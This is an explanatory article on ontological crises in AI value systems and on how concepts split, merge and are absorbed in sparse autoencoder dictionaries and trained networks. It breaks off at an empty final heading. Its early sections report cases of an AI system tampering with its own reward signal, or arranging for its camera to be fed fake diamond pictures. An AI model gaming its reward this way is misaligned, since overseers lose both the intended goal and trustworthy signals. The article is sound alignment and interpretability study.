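# What happens to a value when the concept it rests on splits, merges or is refined

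## What is an ontological crisis, and how could a trained network have one?

An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces the concepts its goal refers to and the goal becomes undefined or ambiguous in terms of the new ones. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, but people can have ontological crises too. For example, if someone who wants to protect people revises their concept of a person after learning what other apes can do, it may no longer be clear to them whom they want to protect.

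In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016) explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that computer scientists use the word more narrowly, for the way a particular system represents reality. This section uses the narrower sense, in which an ontology is the set of concepts that an agent, a person or a network uses to represent the world. A concept groups some cases together and leaves others out. A value is whatever makes an agent favour some outcomes over others. In mathematics, a value is usually written as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A utility function therefore depends on an ontology to supply the list of possible outcomes.

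Peter de Blanc first defined the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his setup, programmers give an agent an ontology that they understand and a utility function over it. They let the agent upgrade its ontology, because an agent that could never do so would not be very powerful. Suppose that the agent has learned classical physics and that its goal is to hold a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics the movement of atoms determines the temperature, so the utility function is a function of how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor basic, and the new ontology may not mention them at all. This change doesn't affect the region's temperature, and the agent predicts its surroundings better than before, but it has lost the connection between its description of the world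 and the quantity that its programmers wanted it to hold constant.

Let O₀ be the set of states in the old ontology and O₁ the set in the new one. The utility function U: O₀ → ℝ assigns a real number to each state in O₀. The agent now plans in O₁, where U is undefined, so the agent cannot rank its options without a translation. De Blanc proposed a map from new states back to old ones, which is one of several candidate rules for passing a value on.

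It can be unclear how to carry a goal over into a new ontology, even though physicists did work out what temperature is in quantum terms. The LessWrong tutorial *ontology identification* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. When the agent discovers atomic nuclei, the common-sense repair is to reread "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons". But nuclei also contain neutrons, and carbon-14 has eight where ordinary carbon has six, so it is heavier but forms the same bonds. The old goal doesn't determine whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the question couldn't be stated in the old ontology. The tutorial compares this with judging the moral standing of chimpanzees after having met only human beings and things like rocks.

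An agent with a broken goal may keep acting. The same tutorial describes a diamond-maker with unlimited computing power that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. If it saw quantum experiments, it would probably conclude that an enormous computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation. It is unclear what this would lead it to do in the real universe.

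### Goals defined over percepts

An agent whose utility function is defined over percepts (raw sensory inputs) avoids the crisis altogether. The range of signals its sensors can deliver stays the same when its concepts change, so the utility function keeps its domain. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a goal of this kind, since it tries to maximise the values that arrive on a reward channel.

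De Blanc considered defining goals over percepts and rejected it, because the builders of an agent care about changes in its environment. Any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. *Ontology identification* gives the example of a version of AIXI that wants pictures of diamonds. It can get them by arranging for something to seize its camera and show it pictures, even if no diamond exists. A goal over percepts stays well defined because it is no longer about the outside world, and that makes it unsuitable for most purposes.

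### Four ways a concept can change

In the temperature example, an entire physical theory is replaced at once. Most conceptual changes are smaller, and their effect on a value depends on the kind of change.

In a split, two or more finer concepts (the children) replace a coarse one (the parent) and divide its cases between them. For example, someone on a diet who avoids fat learns to tell saturated from unsaturated fat. Their resolution to avoid fat is now ambiguous, since it could cover both kinds or only one. If only saturated fat does the harm, a rule against both is too broad.

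In a merge, one concept replaces several, or several come to share a single representation. Suppose a reader buys everything by one crime novelist and refuses to read another, then learns that both names belong to the same woman. The reader now has two conflicting judgments of one author. If the liking prevails, it extends to the books the reader used to avoid.

Refinement draws a finer distinction inside a concept or corrects its boundary, and the old concept may well survive it. Suppose a school bans nuts to protect allergic children, and a teacher then learns that botanists class the peanut with peas and beans. If the ban follows the corrected boundary, it allows peanuts and becomes too narrow for its purpose, which the cruder concept served better. A correction that moves the boundary outward can make a value too wide.

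De Blanc's example is a case of replacement, in which the old concept disappears and has no obvious successor. Pärnpuu and LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Ontological Crisis* both use the everyday example of a believer who loses faith in God. A goal such as obeying God's commands becomes undefined, but other goals can survive for a different reason. Pärnpuu's former believer may go on helping the poor out of concern for the common good. Sometimes nothing can be carried over, as in Pärnpuu's example of a system given the goal of locating its user's sister when the user turns out to have no sister.

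The boundaries between these kinds are blurry. A physicist who thinks quantum theory gives a better account of atoms without abolishing them might call the temperature case a refinement. The effect on the value depends on whether the new concepts still uniquely pick out the thing the old value was about.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, writing on the Alignment Forum, use "model splintering" for the breakdown of one world-model's features and concepts in the move to another, and "value splintering" for cases where a value function, reward or goal becomes invalid as a result. A model can splinter without affecting the values. For example, the temperature-keeping agent could learn that whales are not fish and lose a concept without losing any part of its goal. Even a change in a concept that the goal mentions may do no damage, provided that every sensible way of carrying the goal over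 to the new model leads to the same judgments about the cases that actually come up.

One of Armstrong and Gorman's examples is a reward meant to track the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors spread over the Earth's surface. Normally the readings match the actual concentration, so nobody has to decide which of the two the reward was about. They stop matching once an AI system tampers with its own reward signal. Armstrong and Gorman trace such failures to the fact that most descriptive labels stand for bundles of correlated features, so the concept breaks down when the features stop being correlated. A commenter on their post wondered how this differs from underspecification, the machine-learning term for when many different predictors fit the same data about equally well. The two overlap a lot, but underspecification can arise with a fixed vocabulary of features,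 while splintering also covers changes in the vocabulary. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a shift in the statistics of the data, which retraining can in principle correct, and a shift in what a category means. Its example is "transparency", which splits when people apply the word to systems that can produce plausible but false explanations of themselves.

### What differs in a trained network

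De Blanc's programmer could look at the ontology and write down utilities, but nobody does this for a neural network. Deep learning adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well in training, and whatever ontology and values it ends up with are by-products. Training on a reward signal also doesn't give the network the protection against ontological crises that a goal defined over percepts has, because a deployed model usually receives no reward and acts on the dispositions it acquired in training.

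When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A concept here is a pattern in the activations that correlates with some property of the input. Researchers often look for one with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that they fit to predict the property.

Values can take several forms. Some are dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are scores from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on human comparisons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) mentions training methods that optimise a language model against such learned preference models. A value can also be a readout, a number that depends directly on a network's activity patterns.

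Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give an example of a readout in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two open-weight language models choose between pairs of tasks and estimated a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a probe to predict that utility from the activations x with the formula w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. On tasks the probe had not seen, predicted and measured utilities correlated at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, the direction w also influenced choice. The team added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Moving from full strength against a task to full strength in its favour raised the probability that the model chose that task from about 0.01 to about 0.99.

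De Blanc's U returns nothing when given a state from the wrong ontology, so the failure is obvious, whereas the readout w·x + b returns a number for any activations. If further training rearranges the patterns so that x no longer means what it meant when the readout formed, the readout still produces a score, and later stages of the network may act on it. A network therefore never has to stop and translate its goal. Its version of the crisis would be that it scores cases nobody had in mind, in ways nobody chose.

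Training can also change a readout that it doesn't target. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the model Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the current line of work is to succeed. They trained 50 versions of the model, each to pick a particular word from lists. After training, the preferred word scored highest on this axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, although the training objective didn't refer to the axis. The axis is closer to confidence than to liking, so this result needs careful interpretation.

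The patterns themselves change a good deal during a network's initial training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared snapshots of a small language model, Pythia-1B, at different stages of training and found that detectors for particular words or word fragments were replaced by detectors for more abstract grammatical concepts, even after accuracy had levelled off. Later training can have a similar effect. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studied image classifiers that learned one task and then another. Much of the information about the first task remained after the second, but it no longer lined up with the old concepts. A linear translation restored most of the lost accuracy. This is fairly close to the predicament of de Blanc's agent, whose new ontology contains the relevant facts but whose old readout cannot use them.

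However, more training does not have to cause an ontological crisis. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning and one tuned to follow instructions. The probes still transferred, even though the activations had rotated. In a preliminary check, successors trained by reinforcement learning alone had hardly moved from their base models. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in the underlying representations, so a model's behaviour may be a poor guide to how far its concepts have shifted.

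A network's concepts can shift even while its weights stay fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of familiar words, such as "apple" and "bird", whose order came from a walk over a hidden grid or from neighbouring pairs on a hidden ring. With enough text, the activations for the words took on the layout of the grid or ring. For one ring, the activations for "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer and almost opposite each other in a later one. The activations for the days of the week changed less, keeping their usual circular order in the dominant components and showing the new order only in weaker ones.

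A model that has formed the new arrangement may still be unable to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked open-weight models to apply a simple rule to positions on the hidden grid. On a four-by-four grid the models scored about 40%, while some exceeded 75% when the prompt described the grid explicitly. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) has since reported that worked examples can get models to use such representations. A concept may therefore change inside the network without affecting behaviour until a later prompt leads the model to use it.

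The LessWrong entry says that a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. *Ontology identification* predicts that the problem will appear early, since a system is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. Probes are of limited help in catching such changes because each probe tests only for a concept that somebody thought to look for. Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to avoid choosing concepts in advance by learning a list of features from the activations.

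## What does a concept split look like in a growing sparse dictionary?

To learn a sparse dictionary, researchers train a small second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the network they want to study. The SAE rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items from the dictionary. Ideally each item, or latent, corresponds to one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network under study represents. Researchers choose the number of latents in advance. If they train an SAE with more latents on the same activations, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. The network under study stays the same, so a growing dictionary is a model of conceptual change but not necessarily an example of it.

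Single neurons would be simpler to study, but many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. Researchers can work out which patterns are present because any one input contains only a few of the features.

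### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be the list of activations for one input. The encoder turns x into a list f with one number per latent:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of weights, b_enc is a list of constants and σ is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Most entries of f come out as zero. A latent fires on an input when its entry is above zero, and the entry gives the strength with which it fires. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

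x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, which is a pattern of activations. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a constant plus the directions of the latents that fired, each multiplied by how strongly its latent fired.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, where S(f) is often the sum of the latents' strengths and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input. Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE could rebuild the activations by firing most of its latents, and no single latent would mean much. But sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, and an SAE can lower its loss in ways that make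 its dictionary harder to understand.

### The base64 latents

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of their examples is base64, which writes binary data, such as an email attachment, as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a single latent fired on all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, which together seemed to cover the same text, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

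Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The team saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed its strong response to a string that stands for six spaces in a row. The third fired on base64 that encodes ordinary readable characters (ASCII text), a distinction the team had not been looking for.

This split is less tidy than the split of fat into saturated and unsaturated, because the children do not divide the parent's cases by a single criterion. Two of the latents depend on whether a character in the base64 string is a letter or a digit, while the third depends on what the string encodes. The digit latent probably exists because the model reads text in chunks called tokens. Two neighbouring digits would normally share a token, so a token with a single digit suggests that the next token will not start with one. This helps the model predict the next token,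 but few people would have thought of single-digit tokens as a kind of base64.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary gives a less specific summary of them. Some of the finer distinctions corresponded to different predictions. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of "denominator" and "theorem", while a finer one for machine-learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier". But latents could both split and merge between one dictionary size and the next, so the coarse and fine latents did not form a simple tree.

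### New latents and redrawn ones

If the conjecture is right, ever larger dictionaries should approach one complete list of basic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They trained eight SAEs on activations from its eighth layer, doubling the dictionary size each time, from 768 to 98,304 latents. The reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of latents firing on a token rose only from about 35 to 44.

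The team compared two dictionaries by copying latents from the larger into the smaller, a method they call SAE stitching. If a copied latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

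Trying every combination would have taken too much computing, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A latent in the larger dictionary counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. For instance, the 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, error rose above its usual level by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one.

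Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Adding these novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. So a good part of what a larger dictionary adds is new, and a novel latent has no parent whose value it could inherit.

For the reconstruction latents, the team linked every latent in one dictionary to its near matches in the other and swapped each linked group as a whole. After the swaps, fewer latents fired on average, because the larger dictionary represents mostly the same information more sparsely. In some groups, two latents from the larger dictionary replaced one from the smaller, which is the familiar pattern. In others, one latent from the larger dictionary closely matched several from the smaller.

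The differences between dictionaries of different sizes are mostly not due to chance in training. When the team compared two dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. The line between novel and reconstruction latents is less firm. Shi, Li and colleagues note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) that the similarities form a continuous range, which the method cuts at a threshold. Leask and colleagues had to move the threshold to 0.4 for a pair of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

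### How six latents become nine

A latent that matches several older ones can arise by composition, in which the dictionary combines existing concepts instead of dividing them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. It rebuilds the activations for a blue square by adding the directions for blue and square, so two latents fire.

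A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. The direction of its "blue square" latent is the sum of the old "blue" and "square" directions, so the reconstruction is equally good, but only one latent fires instead of two. If the sparsity penalty counts firing latents, it falls by half. This pushes an SAE with room for nine latents towards using the combinations, even though they add no information about colours or shapes.

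The larger dictionary has no latent for blue. The change looks like an ordinary split of "blue" into blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, but the "blue square" latent also joins two old concepts, "blue" and "square". It fires only where they overlap, whereas the merge that happens when two pen names turn out to belong to one novelist pools the cases of both old concepts. A value attached to "blue" and another attached to "square" would both bear on the new latent.

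To see whether real latents are composed in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It used 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

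Some of the parts, such as "scientist" for Einstein, are broader categories that include the concept, while others, such as "Germany", are only related to it. Many of the parts resemble latents that a smaller SAE finds directly in the network's activations. The team also gave descriptions of the parts to another language model and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

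These results are evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries approach a list of indivisible features, but they have limits. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and Shi and colleagues note that it analyzed the dictionary's weights without testing what the latents do in the network. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

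### Parents with holes in them

In the base64 case, the parent disappeared and its children covered the same inputs. In feature absorption, the parent seems to survive but stops firing on some of the inputs it should detect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) with a spelling task. They looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that detect a word's first letter, because it is clear which words each latent should fire on.

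One SAE had a latent that appeared to mean "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. But it didn't fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead and carried the first-letter information. The "short" latent's direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but it had no significant effect when the team first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

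Absorption arises when features form a hierarchy, so that the child is present only when the parent is. Shi and colleagues give a compact derivation. Let the parent feature have direction w₁ and the child w₂, perpendicular and of length 1. The activations are then zero, w₁ (parent alone) or w₁ + w₂ (both). Take two latents and a number δ between 0 and 1 that measures how far absorption has gone:

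| | Direction | Strength, parent alone | Strength, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | w₁ | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Child latent | w₂ + δw₁ | 0 | 1 |

When both features are present, the reconstruction is (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁, which equals w₁ + w₂ for any δ. The total strength is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 1, the parent latent does not activate when the child is present.

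Suppose the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in another 5%. The average penalty then falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1, with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies and saw the hole appear. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. The derivation shows why the penalty favors absorption, but it covers one family of solutions and doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs.

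Some splits of a first-letter concept are harmless. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a capital L and one for words beginning with a small l, and anyone who wants all the L words can use both. Absorption is harder to repair, because the exceptions are scattered over latents that seem to be about something else. It would matter most in a latent used to detect deceptive behaviour, which could look reliable on its strongest examples and still miss cases.

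Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. Their absorption rate is the share of words for which a supervised probe classifies the first letter correctly, none of the first-letter latents fire, and a single other latent supplies the letter. Shi and colleagues report mean rates of up to about 0.35 in Chanin's study, rising with dictionary width and sparsity. They add that the rate depends on hand-set thresholds, that the tests on trained models cover only first-letter spelling, and that the measure stops working from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards, where the letter information has moved to another token. Chanin and colleagues think the rate probably understates the problem, since it ignores cases where the first-letter latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the letter together.

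### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A smaller dictionary has the opposite problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features together. They trace this hedging to the reconstruction term of the loss. It gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower.

With the same parent and child, a dictionary with only one latent has lower error if that latent mixes their directions. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 whenever the parent is present. If its direction is w₁, it misses the child in the 5% of inputs that contain both, and the average squared error is 0.05. If its direction is w₁ + 0.2w₂, it adds a little of the child every time the parent is present. This creates a small error when the parent is alone but reduces the error when both are present, and the average falls to 0.04.

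Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but allows more absorption and composition. Sparsity also has to be set correctly. Shi and colleagues cite work that found mixtures of correlated features when too few latents fire and degenerate mixtures when too many do. That work concluded that many commonly used dictionaries let too few fire. Shi and colleagues also point out that a mixed latent is an error only if the network itself keeps the features separate. Networks sometimes merge correlated features, and a dictionary that also merges them may be describing the network correctly.

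### When a split is worth making

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes judging a dictionary by description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone who has the decoder. The sender has to specify which latents fire and how strongly. If L₀ latents fire out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the total is at most roughly L₀(B + log₂D) bits. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, of which 65 fire at 7 bits each, needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although the SAE's reconstruction loses some detail. Very large dictionaries lose part of their advantage because identifying each latent takes more bits.

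Comparing description lengths gives a test for composed latents. Suppose two features, A and B, sometimes occur together. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three: A alone, B alone, and both. The three-latent dictionary fires fewer latents on average, so the ordinary sparsity penalty favours it, but its description length may be longer or shorter. Encoding whether a latent fires takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, where p is the probability that it fires.

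Let A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they coincide in 1%, and the two-latent version takes 0.94 bits against 0.95 for three. If they coincide in 8% of inputs, the three-latent version takes only 0.69 bits. A separate latent for the combination is then worth having because the combination is common enough.

The criterion also favours keeping a parent alongside its child. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, a standard SAE tends to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which never fire together. A hierarchical scheme first encodes whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether there is a bird. If 25% of inputs contain an animal and 5% a bird, the standard scheme takes about 1.01 bits and the hierarchical one 0.99. The saving is small here, but the hierarchical scheme is always shorter. A sparsity penalty, by contrast, always counts against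 it.

The paper's one experiment with trained SAEs used images of handwritten digits. The SAE that gave the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Latents in sparser dictionaries resembled whole digits, and those in denser ones resembled small fragments. The method currently chooses among finished SAEs, so many have to be trained first. The language-model figures are calculations for given settings.

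### Keeping the parent

Parent latents sometimes remain in ordinary dictionaries. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on numerical summaries of about 425,000 scientific abstracts and found "feature families", in which a broad latent fires together with several narrower ones that rarely fire with each other. In astronomy, children typically fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. The pattern was much weaker in computer science, where the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5. A parent that often fires with its children can still have holes, because it can fire in most of their cases and miss the rest.

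Matryoshka SAEs build the hierarchy into training. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) arranged 65,536 latents so that the first 2,048 form a complete dictionary, the first 6,144 form a larger one, and so on through five sizes. The loss sums the reconstruction errors of all five, which trains the early latents to reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the later ones.

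In a model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a standard 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent stopped firing on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE removes much of the gain from this kind of absorption. If the general latent comes early and the "Lily" latent comes late, the small dictionary contains only the general one, and it reconstructs every sentence about Lily less well if that latent doesn't fire on "Lily". The Matryoshka SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its general latent for female names still fired on "Lily".

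On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 latents firing per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a comparable standard SAE. It represented first-letter information with one latent per letter instead of three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Its inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are narrow, and Chanin and colleagues used their analysis of hedging to propose an improved Matryoshka design.

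A dictionary trained with the Matryoshka method can gain fine concepts without losing the coarse ones, so when a parent latent disappears, it is partly because of the training method. Shi and colleagues remark that the nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance, and that whether the network uses that hierarchy is a separate question.

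## Does a splitting dictionary show the network's own concepts changing?

Feature splitting alone is no evidence that a network's concepts have changed. Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split when they trained a larger dictionary, but the language model's weights and activations stayed the same. To see a network's own concepts divide, researchers have to compare the network at different points in its training.

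The finer latents may still mark distinctions the network makes, and some of them were associated with different predictions. But an SAE's training loss also produces splits of its own, so it helps to know which splits to expect from the loss alone.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot coexist

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, where "optimal" means that no small change to the dictionary lowers the loss. The analysis assumes a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths and an ideal encoder that finds the best strengths for every input.

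For two latents whose directions are separated by an angle θ, the main condition is that −cos θ lies between the lowest and highest rescaled strengths that the second latent reaches while the first is inactive. The rescaled strength is (z − m)/m, where z is the second latent's strength on an input and m is its average strength over all inputs, so it equals −1 whenever the second latent is inactive.

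Suppose a "labrador" latent fires with strength 1 on 5% of inputs, so that m = 0.05. Its rescaled strength is −1 when it is silent and 19 when it fires. All labradors are dogs, so the "labrador" latent is silent whenever the "dog" latent is silent, and −1 is the only value available. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so both latents have the same direction. But if the "dog" latent does not fire on labradors, the "labrador" latent sometimes fires while the "dog" latent is silent. The available range is then −1 to 19, which allows any angle.

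An optimal dictionary can therefore replace "dog" with a latent for each breed, or keep a "dog" latent that fires only on breeds without their own latent. The second option is absorption, which Dorrell treats as a form of splitting in which one child is "none of the other breeds". Shi and colleagues showed that absorption is advantageous within one family of solutions. Dorrell's condition applies to every optimal dictionary of this type, and it rules out a child latent that never fires without its parent. So a network could represent both "dog" and "labrador" and the dictionary would still separate them. The condition does allow a looser hierarchy, in which the child sometimes fires without its parent.

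Real SAEs have imperfect encoders, so Dorrell checked one trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On that text, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. There were no violations on English Wikipedia either, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active every time a latent for words like "as" was. On code, a latent that responds to islands and beaches in web text fired on nested indentation, always together with a broader latent for spaces.

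Two latents became parent and child because the text changed between these tests, while the network and the dictionary stayed the same. Even a clear hierarchy among latents therefore depends partly on the data. The check covered one SAE and mostly pairs of latents, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

### How far splitting can go

Dorrell's analysis also implies that, with enough latents, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would instead return a list of true features. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions fire on an input with strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7. A single latent pointing straight at that input gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 5, which lowers the penalty on total strength. Repeating this for every input gives each training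 example its own latent.

Splitting can stop earlier for some data. Data points on the same ray from the decoder's constant term can share a latent, and points within a distance λ of that term need none. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four were active, one for each arm. Where splitting stops therefore depends on the shape of the data and the penalty's weight.

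Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for such an end point in small networks with 64 hidden neurons. The networks learned three parity problems, in each of which they had to tell whether a group of four bits contained an odd number of ones. The team compared the risk of endless splitting to measuring a coastline with ever finer rulers. They computed the effective number of features as F = e^H, where H is the entropy of the latents' shares of total activity. A hundred equally active latents count as 100 features, and rarely active latents add little to the count.

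As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer, F levelled off when the penalty's weight was at least 0.1. At 0.01, F kept rising, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. This fits Dorrell's analysis, in which extra latents are less useful under a heavier penalty. But the task was designed with few meaningful features, and rare latents hardly affect F, so the plateau is weak evidence of where splitting would stop in a language model.

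Absolute counts also vary with the SAE's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings. They did this with a network that learned addition modulo 53. It first memorised its training examples and much later began to solve new ones, a sudden change known as grokking. F dropped sharply when this happened. The drop does reflect a change in the network, but a consolidation rather than a split.

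### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an exact account of how concepts divide during training in deep linear networks. These networks multiply an input by one table of weights and the result by another: ŷ = W₂W₁x. The input x identifies an item, and the network learns to predict its properties. A single table could compute the same function, but learning follows a different course with two.

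The network learns from the correlations between items and properties. A singular value decomposition breaks the table of correlations into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items with the properties that vary with it, and its singular value s measures how strong that association is.

Saxe and colleagues used a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as examples. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. On a common scale, the mode for what all four share has a singular value of √7, or about 2.6. The singular value is √3, or about 1.7, for the contrast between animals and plants, and 1 for each of the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose. Broad contrasts have larger singular values because they involve more items and properties.

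Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. If the weights start out small and random, a grows according to

τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the pace of learning. The factor a is there because the error signal for each table passes through the other, so a mode that is still weak grows slowly. Its strength follows an S-shaped curve, with a long wait and then a fast rise to s. Learning takes about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε), where ε is the starting strength. With ε = 0.001, the network learns the animal–plant contrast after about 4.3τ and the canary–salmon contrast after about 6.9τ. In a network with one table the factor a is missing, and all modes develop on nearly the same timescale.

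Between these two times the network distinguishes only animals from plants. It predicts flying with a strength of 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon, the average of the canary's 1 and the salmon's 0. When it learns the finer distinction, the prediction rises to 1 for the canary and falls to 0 for the salmon. So the prediction that salmon fly grows and then disappears, although no training example paired salmon with flying. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses a similar toy hierarchy and reports that the influence of one training example on another can change sign as the network moves to a finer distinction.

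Saxe and colleagues derived a threshold below which a network doesn't learn a category hidden in noise at all. The threshold depends on how many items and properties the category includes and how reliably they go together. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties clears the threshold at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

### Concepts that divide in language models

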